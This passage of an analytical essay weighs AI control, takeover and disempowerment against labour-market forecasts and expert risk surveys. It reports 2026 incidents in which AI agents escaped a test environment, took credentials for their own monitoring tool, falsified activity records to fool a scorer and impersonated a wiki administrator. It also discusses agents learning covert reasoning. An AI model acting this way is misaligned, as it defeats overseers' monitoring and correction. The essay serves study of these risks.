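Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position in a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and think known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they do not believe companies can simply apply thirty-year-old security methods to AI agents. They now describe control as an unsolved problem, and expect control to keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it.

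In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argued that staying in control would not require drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They remain "cautiously optimistic", but their optimism now depends on work that companies and governments have yet to do. They want research into better control methods, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They expect extra money to achieve more if it is spent on control rather than alignment, which they say has had by far the most attention.

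They still reject the idea that an AI agent outside human control is a catastrophe in itself. They prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out without human help. This is sensible for dangers people can foresee. But the agents in July reached Hugging Face by a route OpenAI had not foreseen, and more capable agents would presumably find more of them.

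Narayanan and Kapoor name three mistakes in their earlier work. They paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, as opposed to widespread use. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they understated how uneven AI progress is, so they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

The first mistake matters most for takeover. Their case for calm relied heavily on the many steps between a laboratory advance and its use in society, but the July agents did their damage before any customer could have bought the main model behind the attack. The second mistake concerns their claim that companies would control AI out of self-interest. OpenAI protected its paying customers but left the same protections off in its own tests, where it had no customers to lose. The profit motive may therefore make AI fairly safe for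 an insurance company but do much less for safety inside the laboratories, where the most capable systems are. Neither mistake refutes their separate forecast about work.

### Whether early failures are reassuring

Narayanan and Kapoor think their continuity hypothesis, one of their main claims, has held up. The hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour will become visible while AI is still too weak to do serious harm, which gives people time to respond. The agents of 2026 were bad at hiding their traces and did limited damage, and the public reaction was fierce. OpenAI paused some of its training, tightened its monitoring and put its largest planned training run on hold. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is still unclear whether companies will change their behaviour meaningfully, and they treat the answer as a test of their framework.

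The hypothesis held up in July, but partly by luck. Signs of trouble were visible inside OpenAI for almost two months before the company understood them. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the discovery was lucky and that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its role because Hugging Face had gone public. War on the Rocks points out that much of what outsiders know comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI also chose the period that the outside investigators examined and supplied their data.

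In another incident, which came to light much more slowly, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated an administrator's name. According to Techdirt, OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that later that month the company disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting them. Such a system would make the continuity hypothesis more useful, because people outside the company could also use the warnings to prepare.

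It is also unclear how well the agents could have hidden from people if they had tried. Wijk and colleagues found that agents did extensive research into altering the records of their own activity to fool the automated scorer. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained a successful falsification. All the falsifications they saw were small, but the investigators had to rely on these same records. They also missed some of the communication and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

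The incidents are good evidence that AI systems at this level of capability fail in ways people can notice. They are weaker evidence about more capable systems, which will probably be better at hiding what they do. Anyone who expected the first serious break-in to go unnoticed should be somewhat reassured, but people who expected laboratories to act on the first signs should be more worried.

### Safeguards against far more capable systems

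Safeguards can fail together, which is one reason to share the AI Futures Project's doubt that control would hold against far more capable systems. Suppose three safeguards each stop 99 percent of dangerous attempts. If their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in a million gets past all three, so 20,000 attempts would have a 2 percent chance of producing even one success. But if one attempt in 1,000 gives an agent control of the computers on which all three safeguards run, about 20 of those 20,000 attempts would succeed.

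The July agents came close to this sort of shared failure. The New Indian Express reports that when they took over OpenAI's research cluster, they also obtained credentials for the security tool that should have been monitoring them. A company can reduce the danger by running its safeguards on separate systems, but a capable agent may need to find only one important connection that the company overlooked.

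Some of the most effective safeguards also depend on partial alignment. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning works only while the agent writes down what it is doing, and many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly. The instructions that OpenAI gives ChatGPT can prevent an attack only if the model tends to follow instructions. The hundredfold reduction is therefore partly evidence about alignment, but Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control depends on safeguards that work without alignment. Limits on access, such as a payment system that accepts only approved accounts, are better evidence for their case because they do not depend on what the agent writes or whether it follows instructions.

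Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that control methods will improve too, and that defenders will also have capable AI. They also reject the premise that any system will become far more intelligent than people with good tools. The 2026 incidents cannot settle that disagreement, because the agents involved were good at finding security flaws but poor at judging what their efforts would gain them. But the incidents make it harder to rely on ordinary engineering alone, since even these agents got out of an environment that one of the best-funded AI companies had tested.

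### What future incidents would show

METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of METR's questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes would reliably address the causes. The answers would help distinguish between the three explanations, especially over several generations of models.

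| What later evidence might show | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Companies use known safeguards in all their internal work, and serious incidents almost stop even as models improve | A lapse in ordinary security |
| Known safeguards prove insufficient, but new control methods stop the incidents and still work on the next models | Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position |
| Safeguards that worked on one generation fail on the next, or training against misbehaviour mainly teaches agents to hide it | An alignment failure that worsens with capability |

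A count of recorded incidents would be a poor guide to how often AI systems misbehave. If the true number of incidents rose from 10 a year to 30 while the share noticed fell from 90 percent to 20, the number on public record would fall from 9 to 6. Investigators would need to know how hard companies had looked for misbehaviour, and to plant some to see how much of it the monitors caught.

On 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions by its Claude models, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on defence in Eurasia Review, reports that several happened in regular use rather than in tests. The real-world impact was minimal, but such cases are evidence against the idea that only reckless test conditions produce this behaviour.

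The same article proposes a clearer sign that people have lost control, which is that an operation continues after the person responsible has ordered it to stop. Neither OpenAI's agents nor AISI's are known to have done that. A laboratory could test its agents for this before an accident happens. It could order thousands of them to stop mid-task, use separate records to check that every one had stopped, and see whether its staff could keep essential services running without them.

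## Whether keeping people in the work keeps them in control

A laboratory can keep essential services running without its AI agents only if enough of its staff still know how to do the work. Some people who take AI takeover seriously want AI to assist workers instead of replacing them as a safety measure, regardless of the effect on wages.

### AI that advises

A hospital pharmacy could use an AI system that reads each prescription and warns the pharmacist about dangerous drug combinations but cannot change an order, or one that rewrites the orders itself. If both were misaligned in the same way, the second could alter 5,000 prescriptions in a morning, while the first would have to mislead a pharmacist each time. An adviser needs fewer permissions than an agent and does less between human decisions. Pharmacists who use the adviser also still do the work themselves, so they may notice when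 its warnings stop making sense, and they can switch it off and check orders by hand.

An AI that only gives advice can still do harm through what it tells people, and AI has already proved more persuasive than professional canvassers. Limiting AI to advice therefore works best if the advice is honest.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has a detailed proposal for making AI honest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not favor any outcome. People could use it to speed up science, to check AI agents' proposed actions and block dangerous ones, and to help build more capable AI safely.

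Today's chatbots learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both kinds of training can produce goals that nobody intended, such as pleasing the user or avoiding shutdown. A Scientist AI would instead learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so if its training data contained many boasts, it should learn that people boast, not that the boasts are true.

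The system's training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers. An election forecast can change how people vote, so if training rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, the system could learn to publish forecasts that cause the results they predict. Bengio and colleagues would ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence.

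In July 2026 Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, which argues mathematically that training this design is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain stated conditions. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in its training would push it to do that. The conditions still need to be tested experimentally, and the argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agents that people build on top of the predictor.

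Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader strategy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as vaccines, secure software and tools for checking public claims. He takes the danger from superintelligent AI seriously, and prefers AI that works in close exchange with a person to AI that runs by itself. His strategy has much in common with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although he worries more about superintelligence than they do.

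*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends building agents that work with people on AI research, so that each improves the other's abilities. It predicts that this "co-improvement" will find important new methods faster than AI could by improving itself, and that people will be better able to understand and steer the progress.

The prediction about speed rests partly on AI being "not mature enough yet" to improve itself fully. Once it is, that reason for keeping people involved will disappear and only the safety reason will remain. Co-improvement could also help AI reach that point sooner. Bengio's most urgent request to AI companies is not to design the next generation with AI they cannot trust, and adding a human partner would not make such AI trustworthy.

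### Competition from systems that act

The writer Gwern Branwen made the main objection to this approach in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that people will want AI to act on its own because waiting for human approval is slow and expensive. Suppose an agent arranges a delivery in 40 steps that take 10 seconds each. Without supervision, it finishes in about 7 minutes. If a person has to approve every step and takes 15 minutes to respond each time, the job takes more than 10 hours.

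Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent than systems that only give advice. A system that can choose actions can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which tools to use, and these choices should improve its answers. If he is right, a company that wanted only advice would still get the best advice from an agent. This second argument is more serious for Bengio than the first, because he hopes his design will be at least as capable as its rivals.

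Branwen has mostly turned out to be right. In April 2026 Bengio told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that agents with goals are what "the world is demanding and building". He now proposes a two-stage answer. First, companies would use the honest predictor to monitor the agents they already have. Later, the predictor could become an agent itself. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. Bengio believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to such an agent, but the argument LawZero published in July does not do so.

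Bengio also has to get someone to build his system. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but training a model to rival the best would cost billions. Wiblin suggested that a leading company would hesitate to move 20 percent of its staff to an unproven method, because it would fall behind its main competitor if the method failed. Bengio thought companies were concentrating on small improvements to their existing methods because competition between them was so fierce.

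Companies could keep much of the speed by requiring approval only for the steps that matter. If the delivery agent needs a person for just 2 of its 40 steps, such as signing the contract and paying, the job takes about 37 minutes. Competition is much less of a threat to that kind of oversight than to approval of every step. But the harm may come from one of the other 38 steps, so someone has to know in advance which steps are dangerous.

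A law could also require every competitor to keep the same checks, so that none would lose business by keeping them. Foreign rivals would still have an advantage, which is one reason Bengio wants a treaty whose members promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate other countries. Competitive pressure, like the market failures that Acemoglu and his co-authors describe, is a good reason to doubt that companies will keep AI in an assisting role on their own, but it does not make their failure to do so inevitable.

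### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control slowly, without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how institutions might come to depend so little on human work and judgement that people could no longer influence them. This could happen even if each AI system always did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because they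 have never seen a society without it. The closest examples are states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

If AI did the work, institutions would lose that reason to look after people, and people would find it harder to steer institutions deliberately. A strike achieves little at a firm that does not need the strikers, and people without wages have little money to spend or withhold. Culture would also lose a safeguard. In the past, beliefs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when the community failed, but AI could keep spreading such beliefs without human followers.

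One institution may not be able to make up for people's loss of influence in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, the companies that gained most from replacing workers would have more money to spend on lobbying.

At first, people might grow richer while gradually losing influence over what happens. In the worst case, they would struggle to afford food because AI systems could outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this process.

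Whether human work stays necessary matters much more for gradual disempowerment than for a sudden takeover, since people's influence would come largely from being needed. Someone confident that human work will stay necessary for 50 years has good reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment during that time. But healthy wages today are weak evidence that it will stay necessary. In a simplified model illustrated in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

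People could also keep their jobs but lose the influence that came with them. Suppose a legislator asks an AI system which law to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means. She is an augmented worker by any ordinary standard and still casts the vote, but she may decide very little.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies and computers, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. If AI were aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask it whether they were about to lose power, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critique guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration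 of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But it offers little reassurance to people with no job and no shares, who would lose their influence whether a machine or a billionaire gained it.

The critique also argues that AI might run some things better than people, so handing decisions to aligned AI could be a good outcome. That depends on the AI being aligned with the public as well as with its owner. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors said that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve problems that require cooperation. The co-author was unsure whether AI diplomats, each representing a small state in an arms race, would agree to stop it or commit their governments to ever more elaborate threats.

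Two critics expect people to resist, for different reasons. According to the critique, a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also push back, through protest, new laws and open conflict. People also respond to what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

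Jedlička is right that a forecast in which nobody seriously resists is incomplete. Hollywood screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI, and local campaigns have stopped data centres. But the screenwriters had power because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where influence comes from, resistance will work best while most people still have jobs, so waiting to see what happens would be risky.

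### Workers who stop checking

Working with AI can also weaken people's ability to supervise it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that people stop practising skills when a machine is reliable, and then lack those skills when it fails. A better machine can therefore leave more errors in the final result. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and an alert reviewer catches 90 percent of the mistakes, leaving 10. A later version gets 20 wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches 30 percent, leaving 14.

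In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues concluded that augmentation is "not inherently safe" for this reason. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from an American government database of occupations and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, describe up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, rated the severity of each and labelled it as automation or augmentation.

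The researchers then sorted the scenarios into categories. Capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop exercising judgement, accounted for 21.3 percent of the scenarios, and 97.0 percent of these came from augmentation. Most described workers who no longer questioned or checked what the agent produced. The largest category, at 30.6 percent, was mistaken actions by agents, such as misreading a situation or giving bad advice. More than two-thirds of these also involved augmentation, so a person was present and might act on the mistake.

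These percentages describe what one language model wrote, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often such harms occur. A different model or prompt might have given different results. The prompt described a framework that already listed overreliance on agents as a risk, which may have made the model more likely to write about it. The 97.0 percent figure also follows partly from the definitions, because a worker can become too dependent on an assistant only if she is still doing the job. If an agent replaced her, the scenario would probably count as a job loss instead.

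As a check, 45 workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios from their own line of work, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. A second language model rated all the scenarios as even more plausible, but not at all original. The study is therefore useful as a list of things for employers to watch for, but researchers would have to observe people to find out whether they really lose skills.

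*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent. When the researchers took it away for an exam, the students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well in the exam as the students without AI. The tool's design therefore made a large difference, at least for beginners.

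Experienced workers may be at risk too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help spot growths. The share in which doctors found a growth that could become cancerous fell from about 28 percent to 22 percent. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have caused part of the fall. But the doctors were skilled specialists, and the change appeared within months.

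### Empowering people with bad intentions

Keeping a person in charge of an AI system doesn't protect against harm that person intends. AI that makes ordinary workers more capable can do the same for criminals. The tools that Acemoglu and his co-authors call expertise-levelling are especially worrying. If AI lets a technician do part of a doctor's job, similar AI might let a swindler write malicious software or help an amateur make a virus.

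Even a small share of malicious users could matter. Suppose 100 million people use a tool and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people, want to cause mass harm. If the tool raises the share of those 1,000 who are able to do it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the number of dangerous people rises from 1 to 10. This could happen even if nearly all the other users benefit from the tool and the AI never disobeys anyone.

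An honest predictor would not solve this problem, because accurate answers are useful to criminals too. LawZero's design includes a guardrail that blocks answers whose estimated risk is too high, but Bengio acknowledges that someone could remove it. He told Wiblin he now thinks that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control of AI, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the accident.

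Past dictators have needed many people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues note that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and some of them may refuse an order. AI that made each officer ten times as productive would let a government manage with a tenth as many officers and choose the most loyal. Keeping people in the work protects the public only if there are enough of them and they are free enough to refuse.

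Buterin's strategy of favouring tools that help defenders more than attackers is a partial answer, but many tools help both. Software that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its network or a criminal break into it, so much depends on who gets the software first and how quickly the hospital acts.

### When human involvement amounts to control

Human involvement gives people control if they can change what the system does. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators, says that reviewers need competence, time, information and authority. It also says people should be able to continue the work when the system is unavailable. The table applies these conditions to a bank employee who reviews an AI system's loan decisions.

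| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to judge an application herself | She has only ever approved the AI's decisions |
| Time | Enough time to read the difficult cases | With 400 cases in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each |
| Information | The original documents | She sees only the AI's summary, which repeats its mistakes |
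| Authority | Permission to reject a decision or stop the system | Her manager treats every rejection as a delay |
| A way to continue | Colleagues who can process loans without AI | Nobody remembers how |

People do not need to review everything. Wu and colleagues would let AI do more on its own where a qualified person can easily check the result, where someone can correct a mistake before it does serious harm, and where little is at stake. An AI system could sort a bank's incoming mail without much supervision, but a person should decide whether to evict a family.

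Competence is the hardest condition to maintain. The routine tasks that companies can most safely give to AI are often the ones that teach beginners to recognise a bad result. A bank with excellent reviewers today could have none in 20 years, even if its oversight rules stay the same. If AI is part of the reason that firms are hiring fewer young people for office jobs, this loss of competence has already begun. Wu and colleagues recommend deliberately leaving some routine tasks to people. In a survey, for example, researchers would classify some of the answers themselves before seeing the AI's version, which would influence their judgement.

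The usual statistics on augmentation don't show how much time workers spend correcting the AI, or whether they could overrule it. In Singapore, for example, 28.5 percent of firms reported using AI, and 70.7 percent of those said it had made workers more productive. More firms reported redesigning jobs than cutting staff. Wu and colleagues want employers to also record the time spent on corrections and whether workers can overrule the AI, along with the effects on workers' skills over several years.

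These conditions are reasonable, but they come from a workshop and no one has yet tested them as a set. They are also much easier to meet in a bank than in an AI laboratory. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in less than a week in July, and a person spending one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them. A laboratory therefore has to use AI to monitor its agents, and its staff have to know whether they can trust the monitor. They would need to check a sample of its verdicts against the original records, and to have the authority to stop the agents when the two don't match.

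## How AI safety researchers and forecasters handle the two questions

Researchers can't yet observe whether the economy will still need human workers in 2050 or whether people will still be in control, so those who want numbers have to ask people for forecasts. Over the past decade, they have surveyed thousands of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters. Most of these surveys cover only work or only catastrophe, and the few that cover both treat them as separate questions.

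### Economists on growth and jobs

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the American economy, both as they expected it to develop and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and could write a prize-winning book and negotiate the contract for it. The scenarios specify what AI can do, but not how widely people use it.

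The 69 economists who took part gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary (2026). Their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5 percent a year without any assumption about AI, a little above official projections, and 3.5 percent if AI progress was rapid. In the rapid scenario, they expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. AI would account for roughly half of that fall, or 10 million jobs. So even if machines overtake people at most tasks, these economists expect most American adults to be in the labour force two decades later.

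They were not confident about this. In the rapid scenario, their 80 percent range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Kokotajlo's group disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about when strong AGI will arrive, but two economists could agree that it will arrive in 2030 and still make very different forecasts about work.

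The questions were about growth, productivity, participation, inequality and policy. In the comments, some economists listed existential risk, along with war and social collapse, as a reason growth might be extremely high or low. Economists could easily have this worry without it showing in their forecasts. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an AI takeover will end paid work by 2050, and otherwise expects participation of 60 percent. Her median forecast is 60 percent, the same as a colleague's who has never thought about takeover. Her 80 percent range would also leave out the takeover, because it excludes the lowest 10 percent of possibilities.

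### AI researchers on automation and extinction

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking about both automation and extinction. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main figures from 1,580 researchers who had published at leading venues.

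The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50 percent date was 2098. This is odd, because a machine better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job. The people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Respondents might think, like Huang, that a job is more than its tasks, or the word "occupation" might make them picture particular people at work. Since a change of wording moves the date by 56 years, neither date deserves much weight on its own.

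The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5 percent in 2023. The average was about 18 percent, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 percent.

Researchers disagree much more than these summary figures suggest. In 2023, the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). (The language models' answers were much closer together, but probably reflected what people had written.) Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, so the results could be too high if worried people were keener to answer. The results could also be out of date, and staff of the leading laboratories are probably underrepresented. The researcher who runs the survey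 says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

The 2023 round contains the best evidence that one person can be both optimistic about AI in general and worried about its dangers. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought that very capable AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and 48 percent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all respondents held both views. Expecting a good outcome is not the same as expecting AI to empower workers, though, since someone might look forward to a world without work.

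A much smaller survey, conducted by the technology publication Cybernews in October 2026, had a similar result. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5 percent of the 103 researchers surveyed expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. About 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The two shares total about 112 percent, so at least 12 percent of the researchers must have given both answers.

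Estimates from individual researchers are harder to use. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because the researchers were estimating different things. Irving and Nanda gave theirs in a series of interviews whose makers acknowledge that their interviewees are not representative.

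In another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks on the same scale for the period from 2025 to 2030. They thought five of the risks, including "inequality & unemployment" and "dangerous capabilities", had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the two ratings may refer to very different kinds of harm. The question wording published by MIT FutureTech shows that experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk separately, so their answers do not show whether they expected mass unemployment and dangerous AI to arrive together.

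### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much to run as a person. This definition is demanding, but less so than that of strong AGI.

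The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Panellists gave these dates on the assumption that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Their median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen moves the experts' date for an even chance of AGI to about 2057.

The experts also gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes this century, which works out at about 20 percent overall. These conversions are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. A writer could use the same survey to report that experts think AGI is more than thirty years away, or that they see a one in five chance of it within thirteen years.

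On average, the panel's experts also gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of a normal technology. They gave another 35 percent chance that it would matter more, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans, so the typical expert has not chosen between the two worldviews.

The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next wave, which comes closest to linking work and catastrophe. The Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years. They answered for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

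| AI progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The median expert considers a catastrophe this century five times as likely if AI progress is rapid. Learning that AI was still only an assistant in 2030 would therefore be a good reason to worry less, but not to stop worrying, since even then the experts see a 2 percent chance that AI will help kill more than 800 million people.

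The lower numbers apply only if AI remains an assistant because it cannot do much more. Someone who expects augmentation because adoption is slow cannot take reassurance from them, since a laboratory could in that case already have systems that match the second row of the table. The question also excludes takeovers that kill few people, but includes mass deaths caused by criminals or governments using AI.

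The wording of the Institute's questions has caused confusion before. In 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. A reader objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The Institute changed its report. The two numbers may well be close, but a panellist who thinks her colleagues are too cautious would answer the two questions differently.

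### The question nobody has asked

No survey appears to have asked the same people both how likely a catastrophe is if AI leaves workers thriving and how likely it is if AI replaces them.

| Survey | What it asked about work | What it asked about catastrophe | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Growth and participation in each AI scenario | Nothing directly; some economists raised it in comments | An estimate of catastrophe |
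| AI Impacts | When machines could do every task and every occupation | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Any link between the answers |
| LEAP | Economic effects, in a separate wave | Chance of mass death in slow and rapid scenarios | A scenario based on what happens to workers |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Harm from inequality and unemployment | Harm from 23 other risks | Whether the harms would occur together |

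The gap matters because people can make the same forecasts about work and catastrophe while holding opposite views of how the two are connected. Suppose three forecasters each put the chance that AI will have replaced most workers by 2035 at 30 percent, and the chance of an AI catastrophe in the following 20 years at 10 percent.

| Forecaster | Chance of catastrophe if workers are thriving in 2035 | Chance of catastrophe if AI has replaced most workers |
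|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0 percent | 33 percent |
| David | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Elena | 14 percent | 0 percent |

Carla believes that only AI capable of replacing workers could be dangerous, and that employers would adopt it at once. David thinks the danger comes from laboratories, regardless of what happens in workplaces. Elena thinks mass unemployment would frighten governments into restricting AI in time, so she worries more about a future in which everyone is content. If workers are thriving in 2035, Carla should stop worrying, David should not change his mind, and Elena should worry more. Existing surveys cannot distinguish between these three views, even though they differ on whether good outcomes for workers mean a lower risk of takeover.

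Combining separate surveys does not solve the problem. The economists' loss of 10 million jobs and the LEAP experts' 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 both assume rapid progress, but they come from different groups. Asking about benefits and risks in different months creates a similar difficulty. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the wave after the one on catastrophe, LEAP's forecasters said rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and double growth in advanced economies. A person can believe all of this, because a median forecast of life expectancy describes a middling future and leaves room for a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. But a newspaper that reported only one of the two waves would give its readers a one-sided picture.

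### An attempt to close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger AI poses this century, to see whether they could make progress by talking. It published the study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in 2024. The concerned group consisted of specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

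In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse to fewer than a million people, or to an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and fed would not count, so the results are not estimates of takeover itself.

The concerned group put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The participants exchanged arguments for weeks, but neither group moved far towards the other.

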